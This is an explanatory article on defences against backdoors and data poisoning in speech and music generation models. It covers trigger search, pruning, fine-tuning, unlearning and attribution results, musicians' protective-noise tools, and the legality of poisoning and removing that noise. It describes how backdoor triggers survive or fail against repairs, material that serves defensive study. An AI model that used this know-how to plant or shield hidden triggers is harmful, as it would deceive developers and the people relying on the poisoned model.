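A developer who suspects a backdoor can search for its trigger. For each possible answer, an algorithm looks for the smallest change that makes the model give that answer to almost any input. If the answer "open" needs a far smaller change than every other answer, someone may have planted a trigger for it. The method is most practical when there are few possible answers. It would be harder to use on a speech recogniser that can write any sentence, or on a trigger such as a change of pitch, which isn't a fixed sound.

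Developers can prune a poisoned model without finding the trigger. They run clean recordings through the model, remove the neurons that respond least, and retrain the pruned model on clean data. This method assumes that some neurons serve only the backdoor and respond little to ordinary recordings.

In *Gradient Norm-based Fine-Tuning for Backdoor Defense in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Zhou, Lin and Liu (2025) found that pruning badly damaged models that recognise spoken commands. They poisoned 10% of the training data and gave the defender 5% of the clean data. On one common network, averaged over five attacks, pruning reduced the attack success rate from 91.72% to 25.04%, but it also reduced accuracy on clean recordings from 94.54% to 31.62%.

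Their own method keeps all the neurons. They noticed that neurons involved in the backdoor tend to have larger gradients on clean recordings than neurons that serve only the normal task. They therefore fine-tune the model on clean data with the loss

$$J(\theta)+\lambda\lVert\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\rVert,$$

where the second term penalises large gradients and $\lambda$ sets its weight. On the same network, attack success fell to 9.73% and clean accuracy was 90.40%. The method was less effective on a smaller network, where the attacks still succeeded 32% of the time on average and clean accuracy fell by ten percentage points.

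The results are encouraging because some of these attacks had withstood earlier repairs. *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound* (2023) reported that its two triggers, one based on pitch and the other on changing the speaker's voice, largely resisted ordinary fine-tuning and pruning. Zhou and colleagues reduced the success rates of both attacks from at least 92% to between 3% and 17%. However, none of the attacks tested was designed to withstand the gradient penalty.

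#### Is clean data enough?

Ordinary fine-tuning on clean recordings weakens backdoors more in some models than in others. In *Fake the Real* (2023), it halved the effect of a backdoor in a command recogniser but made little difference to one in a speaker recogniser, even after 20 passes through the data.

Newer models show the same variation. Krčo and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper on clean speech to remove the voice-triggered backdoor, and at most 2.3% of the attacks still worked afterward. The clean speech didn't have to include the target speaker. In a larger model that handles several kinds of input, fine-tuning on one of the same datasets reduced the attack's average success rate only from 46.5% to 32.5%.

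Yun and colleagues found that the usual amount of fine-tuning left their backdoored HuBERT model vulnerable. Training for 80,000 steps on up to 100 hours of labelled speech was more promising but took about 12.8 times as long. Pruning 60% of the weights reduced the word error rate on triggered speech from 98.4% to 37.3%, which was still more than three times the error rate on clean speech.

The component study of speech language models showed that which layers the developer retrains also matters. A music company would also have to know which songs were clean. It might rely on licensed recordings received directly from a label, though a label that opposed AI training could have added protective noise to them.

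### Can a music generator forget?

If a developer knows which tracks are poisoned, the surest repair is to retrain the model without them. Machine unlearning is meant to achieve a similar result with much less computation. In *No Encore*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) report the first attempt they know of to apply unlearning to a text-to-music model. They wanted to let artists opt out after a model had been trained, not to repair poisoning.

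They used the smallest MusicGen and about 500 tracks from Pond5, which supplied some of MusicGen's training music. Their first method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training. For a step size $\eta$, each step changes the parameters to

$$\theta'=\theta+\eta\nabla_\theta J_{\text{forget}}(\theta),$$

where $J_{\text{forget}}$ is the loss on the tracks to forget. The plus sign makes the model worse at predicting them. The second method, random labelling, keeps each track's description but pairs it with unrelated music, so that the model loses the connection between them.

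The researchers measured sound quality with Fréchet Audio Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real music. A higher distance means worse quality. They used CLAP to measure how well the music matched the prompt.

| Model | Distance, Pond5 (to forget) | Distance, MusicCaps (to keep) | CLAP, Pond5 | CLAP, MusicCaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.33 | 4.91 | 0.349 | 0.280 |
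| Gradient ascent | 3.87 | 9.46 | 0.351 | 0.226 |
| Random labelling | 3.88 | 9.93 | 0.320 | 0.239 |

Successful unlearning would have changed the scores a lot on Pond5, the music the model was meant to forget, and very little on MusicCaps, the music it was meant to handle as before. Instead, the distance rose by about 0.5 on Pond5 and by 4.6 to 5.0 on MusicCaps. After gradient ascent, the model matched the Pond5 prompts slightly better than it had at the start. *No Encore*, a workshop paper that describes its results as preliminary, concludes that existing unlearning methods don't work when applied directly to text-to-music models.

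Kim and colleagues also didn't compare their models with one retrained without the 500 tracks, so they couldn't directly measure how much successful unlearning should have changed the models. They didn't test a backdoor trigger either. A model might become worse at reproducing a poisoned song but still respond to the trigger phrase or sound it learned from that song. To test this, researchers could fine-tune MusicGen on poisoned clips, unlearn those clips, and then check whether the trigger still works and how well the model generates ordinary music.

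#### Finding the tracks responsible

Unlearning requires a list of poisoned tracks, and training-data attribution might help a developer make one. If a prompt for a banjo produced a flute, the developer could look for the training tracks that most influenced the result. Sony AI's researchers tried this kind of attribution on a diffusion model trained on 115,000 tracks. Sony AI describes the method as comparing the model's behaviour before and after unlearning selected samples.

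Forgetting each of the 115,000 tracks separately would take a great deal of computation. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) describes a shortcut that works in the other direction. The developer makes the model forget the generated song, which changes its parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, then measures how much worse it has become on each training track $x_i$. In simple form, the track's score is

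$$s_i=J(x_i;\theta')-J(x_i;\theta).$$

A high score suggests that the track influenced the song. According to the paper, earlier versions of this approach rely on approximations, depend heavily on their settings and offer little control over how much the model forgets.

Researchers also need known answers to check such scores against. Yu and Liu (2026), in *TrueMuse*, created some by fine-tuning open music generators on one to six clips of a melody, instrument, artist or genre. They made 648 fine-tuned models and 95,456 pieces of music, then tested whether attribution methods could find the clips used for fine-tuning. The methods compare generated music with training clips and don't need access to the model. Performance varied widely across settings, and Yu and Liu conclude that attribution remains difficult. They left out Sony AI's method because its code isn't public.

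Attribution therefore hasn't been tested as a repair for poisoning either. Sony AI reports no experiment with poisoned tracks, and finding an influential track doesn't remove its influence. An attack may also spread its effect over hundreds of songs, none of which has an unusually high score. And the developer has to notice a strange output before tracing it, which is unlikely if a backdoor responds only to a rare phrase. Researchers could test attribution by replacing some of TrueMuse's known clips with poisoned ones and checking whether it finds them.

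### How mature is each defence?

The largest gap in the evidence is for music generators. The only known experiments on them test unlearning and attribution, and neither kind used poisoned data. Few studies test defences against attackers who know how the defence works. In the table, "none known" means no known published tests, and "unclear" means the evidence doesn't settle the question. Companies may use some of these measures without saying so.

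| Defence | Tested on audio? | Tested on a music generator? | Tested against an attacker who knows it? | Known to be in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance records | Unclear | None known | Unclear | Suno's old code grouped files by source; use against poisoning unclear |
| Comparison with trusted copies | Unclear | None known | Unclear | Unclear |
| Caption checks | Unclear | None known | None known | Unclear |
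| Clustering | Yes, spoken commands | None known | Partly: a loud trigger defeated it | Unclear |
| Finding examples learned too fast | Unclear | None known | Unclear | Unclear |
| Augmentation | Yes, but seven backdoors survived it | None known | Unclear | Yes, for general training |
| Friendly noise | None known | None known | Unclear | Unclear |
| Testing inputs (STRIP, STEP) | Yes, several speech tasks | None known | Discussed for STEP, not tested | Unclear |
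| Trigger search | Yes, speech recognition | None known | Unclear | Unclear |
| Pruning | Yes, with heavy damage to some models | None known | Unclear | Unclear |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | Yes, with mixed results | None known | Unclear | Yes, for adapting models; as a repair, unclear |
| Unlearning | Yes, but not against poison | Yes, MusicGen without poison | None known | Unclear |
| Attribution by unlearning | Yes, but not against poison | Yes, Sony AI's model without poison | None known | Unclear |

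## Have musicians' protective tools affected commercial music generators?

No known public evidence shows that protective noise has changed what Suno, Udio or any other commercial music generator learns. Companies sell the technology anyway, and one distributor now offers it to its clients. Musicians therefore have to decide whether to use it without knowing if it works on the generators they worry about.

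### From the laboratory to a distributor

In August 2025, Marketplace's *New tools make it harder for AI to train off copyrighted music* reported that Jian Liu, HarmonyCloak's lead researcher, was working towards a September beta of MusicShield. It is unclear whether the beta opened on time. *Protecting Creativity in the Age of AI* (Kilpatrick, 2026) reports that Liu also founded a company, ArtyShield, that August.

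A year later, the distributor Symphonic added ArtyShield's tools to the platform where its clients manage their releases. Besides MusicShield, clients get a tool against voice cloning and two programs that detect AI-generated music and speech. Music Business Worldwide reports that paid tiers offer more protection than the free version.

ArtyShield claims that MusicShield makes a recording harder for AI systems to learn from and that listeners can't hear the change. The company has a commercial interest in both claims. Kilpatrick repeats them on the website of the University of Tennessee Research Foundation, which licensed the technology to ArtyShield, so her article isn't independent either. Neither her article nor the one in Music Business Worldwide reports any measurements. It is also unclear how the commercial version works. Music Business Worldwide says it adds noise that makes a track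 seem to contain nothing to learn, which is HarmonyCloak's method, but MusicShield's project page describes shifting a track's features towards those of another track.

iMusician, another distributor, says in its blog post *Data Poisoning in Music* that the protective tool Poison Pill launched in beta in October 2025 and that its founder, Ben Bowler, closed it in April 2026. According to the post, it closed because musicians' general distrust of AI technology made it hard for the company to find partners. T3's *This music protection software punches back at AI cloning songs and artists* describes My Music My Choice, a tool from Binghamton University and the startup Cauth AI. Its developers have tried it on 150 tracks, but it targets cloning software, not AI training.

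### What would count as evidence?

In the only known trial on a commercial generator, Benn Jordan had Suno extend protected songs, but the model had already finished training. When CityNews asked Suno and Udio about AI music in general for *'It's high-tech theft'* (2026), Suno didn't respond and Udio didn't comment. Neither company has made any known statement about protective noise.

Timing could explain why there is no visible effect. Suno's leaked code dates from 2023 and 2024, and the company told the record labels in May 2025 that it had downloaded audio from YouTube, all before the planned MusicShield beta. There are probably few protected songs too, although no count is available. A thousand protected albums of 41 minutes each would total about 683 hours, or 0.18% of the 382,000 hours listed in Suno's code.

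A convincing test would need songs released since the tools appeared and a generator trained after those songs came out. For example, researchers could recruit 200 artists with albums ready for release and randomly choose which artists' albums to protect. When a company releases its next model, the researchers would ask for music in each artist's style and measure how much closer its output is to the new album than the previous model's output was. If the unprotected albums show a clear gain and the protected ones don't, the protective noise probably caused the difference. If neither group shows a gain, the company may not have collected the albums. Results would be harder to interpret for artists with large back catalogues, because the model could learn their styles from older songs.

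If a new model sounded worse, that would prove little about the effect of protective tools, because Suno and Udio have begun to negotiate licences with record companies and the change could come from different training music. Suno's valuation doesn't settle the question either. Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $5.4 billion in June 2026, about ten times its valuation in an earlier round. Protective noise evidently hasn't deterred investors, but it wouldn't affect a model trained on older recordings anyway.

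Lawsuits may produce evidence sooner than experiments. Universal and Sony learned how Suno obtained its recordings by sending it an interrogatory, a written question that the opposing party has to answer. A plaintiff could use another interrogatory to ask whether Suno looks for protective noise, removes it or discards the songs that contain it. The deadline for gathering facts in that case was 30 September 2026, so the question may have to wait for another lawsuit, and the answer might stay confidential.

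### Would the noise help musicians bargain?

Supporters of these tools often argue that noise can be useful without ruining a model. In MusicRadar's *With this poisoned music out there, we can bring AI firms*, Bowler says that AI companies depend on processing large amounts of music quickly and cheaply, and argues that they would rather pay for clean music than check and clean every track. In Scientific American, Ben Zhao, one of the researchers behind Glaze and Nightshade, makes a similar argument about images. Liu also hopes protection will let artists negotiate payment for training.

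Independent musicians could use more bargaining power. In Straight Arrow News' *Their music may have trained AI. No one asked them either way*, the music publisher Monica Corton describes an agreement sent to members of Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels. She says the agreement didn't mention compensation and included a threat against labels that didn't accept within 48 hours.

How much bargaining power the noise gives musicians depends on how well developers can remove it. At the speed and rental price given earlier, cleaning a 41-minute album with PhonePuRe, the slow speech purifier, would cost a dollar or two. If PhonePuRe worked on music, a developer would have little reason to pay more than that extra for a clean copy. Suno raised more than $400 million in June 2026, so it could afford to clean its whole collection. If no purifier worked, the developer would have to license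 the clean recording or do without it, and the musician could charge up to what the music is worth to the developer.

A musician could release the protected version of a song to the public and sell the clean one to AI companies. Symphonic already has a partnership for such sales, through an opt-in marketplace where developers can license music for training.

Deterring a company from scraping songs is harder than bargaining over single albums, because the company has to fear that the songs will damage its model. *Nightshade* argues that Glaze and Mist are insufficient for deterrence because they are designed to disrupt fine-tuning on mostly protected data. The same objection applies to HarmonyCloak and MusicShield, whose published training tests used only protected music.

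Some of the benefits don't depend on damaging a model. CDM supports Jordan's work partly because it reveals how generators learn from music. Yacura (2024), a law student writing about images, suggests in *Self Defense for Artists in the Age of AI* that Glaze and Nightshade may give artists some peace of mind until there are stricter rules on training data. Brown Political Review's *Pick Your Poison* argues that tools that unite artists have symbolic value, even if they fail technically.

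### What could musicians lose?

Brown Political Review also warns of a false sense of security. Artists who had kept work offline for fear of AI companies might publish it because they trust the tool, and they couldn't withdraw the copies if the protection later failed.

The tools also cannot protect songs that developers already have. The rapper Cadence Weapon told CityNews that he found 129 of his songs in datasets used to train music generators. If he protected a new twelve-track album, it would make up less than 9% of the 141 songs available to developers. An artist with no earlier releases has more to gain, because they could protect all of their songs.

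iMusician says that even small changes to audio can introduce hiss or distortion. It adds that streaming services might reject deliberately altered files, although most have no policy on protective noise.

The noise might also interfere with software that musicians rely on. Kilpatrick writes that MusicShield makes a file difficult for AI models to interpret and caption. As with Poisonify, this could affect a streaming service's recommendations, but there is no known test of this. It would be hard to design noise that misleads unknown AI companies' models but leaves every recommendation system unaffected.

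Protective noise might also interfere with audio fingerprinting, which Universal and Sony used to find their recordings in Suno's training data. If the noise prevented a match, a musician would lose a way to prove that a company had copied the song. Fingerprinting services have to handle compression and background noise, so they would probably still recognise a protected track, but musicians should test this before protecting a whole catalogue.

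### Is it legal to poison your own songs?

iMusician considers it generally legal for artists to add noise to recordings they own, but names no country or legal authority. It contrasts this with an attack on a company's private systems, which it says could be a crime in many jurisdictions.

In the United States, the relevant law would probably be the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. HubSpot's *Poisoning your enemies is generally frowned upon* says there is no direct precedent, but it cites a scholarly article, *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, which suggests that data poisoning could violate the act. The provision HubSpot quotes applies only to someone who knowingly transmits a program or information and intentionally damages a computer without authorisation.

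Intent could therefore distinguish two technically similar cases. In the first, a singer adds noise to her own song so that AI companies learn nothing from it, then sends the file to a streaming service, where it plays normally. If an AI company copies it from there without asking, it would be difficult to call this intentional damage. In the second, someone submits falsely labelled recordings to a shared speech dataset, hoping that voice assistants will fail. That person has a much weaker argument that the damage was unintentional.

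Poison Pill falls somewhere between the two. Bowler said that if enough tracks contained its noise, future models would "start generating random styles, seriously disrupting their usefulness". A musician who announced the same aim would give a company's lawyers evidence of intent, even if the musician altered only their own songs. The company would still have to show that the noise caused damage.

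### Is it legal to remove the noise?

Section 1201 of US copyright law prohibits circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023), computer scientists defending their own tool, say that Glaze likely qualifies as both an opt-out from training and a measure to control access. They call it an open question whether section 1201 applies to removing it. The question also matters for music because the labels are seeking up to $2,500 from Suno for each act of circumvention. If a court treated the cleaning of each track as one act, a twelve-track album could cost a developer up to $30,000, compared with a dollar or two for the cleaning itself.

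US case law makes this outcome unlikely. Under the statute, a measure controls access if it normally requires people to apply some information, process or treatment, with the owner's authority, to reach the work. Saylor (2026), a federal judge in Massachusetts, reviewed earlier decisions on this definition in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint*, an August 2026 ruling in the labels' case against Suno. The ruling explains that a measure doesn't qualify if it blocks one way in and leaves another open, like a house with a locked back door and an unlocked front door. Anyone who has a protected song can play it, copy it or feed it to a model without removing the noise.

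A second case also weakens the argument that noise signals an opt-out. Many website owners use a file called robots.txt to ask automated programs to stay away. A federal court in New York ruled that ignoring this file isn't circumvention because, as Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* (2026) reports, the file controls access no more than a "keep off the grass" sign does. A supporter of protective noise could reply that the noise has a technical effect, whereas robots.txt is only a request. Chambers also describes a California case in which a court held that a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to let people in and keep bots out, can be an access control. But a CAPTCHA blocks a bot before it reaches the page, whereas noise doesn't stop a scraper from getting the whole recording.

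US law also recognises copy controls, which hinder copying or another infringing use. It prohibits trafficking in tools designed mainly to defeat them, but not the act of defeating them. If protective noise counted as a copy control, a company could legally remove it from songs for its own use, but distributing a purifier made for that purpose might be illegal. Even this category fits poorly, because the noise hinders training rather than copying the file, and US courts haven't settled whether training on copyrighted music without permission is infringement or fair use. Authors Alliance's *Suno, Yout, Perplexity AI and §1201* (2025) opposes any use of section 1201 to block AI training, because this could restrict training that copyright law allows.

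Musicians whose songs are on YouTube may have a better claim under section 1201 that doesn't involve noise. YouTube uses a changing code, the "rolling cipher", to hide the address of each media file. Saylor let the labels add a claim that Suno had circumvented the cipher. Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid* (2026) reports a similar decision against Udio in New York. Neither ruling decides whether the cipher is an access control. Music Business Worldwide reports that Saylor also allowed this claim in a proposed class action led by the country singer Tony Justice, so it isn't only open to major labels.

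The European Union's rules are worded more broadly. Article 6 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/29/EC* (2001) requires member states to provide legal protection against the circumvention of "any effective technological measures" by anyone who knows, or has reasonable grounds to know, that they are circumventing them. The article counts a transformation of the work as an effective measure if it achieves its protective purpose. Noise might qualify, but a musician would probably have to show that it hinders training, which nobody has shown for a commercial generator. No known ruling applies the article to protective noise.

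The knowledge requirement could also help a developer that runs every song through the same purifier without checking which ones are protected. Musicians could weaken that excuse by stating in a song's metadata that it contains protective noise. This would also make protected songs easier to find, which suits musicians if the developer discards the songs but not if it removes the noise.
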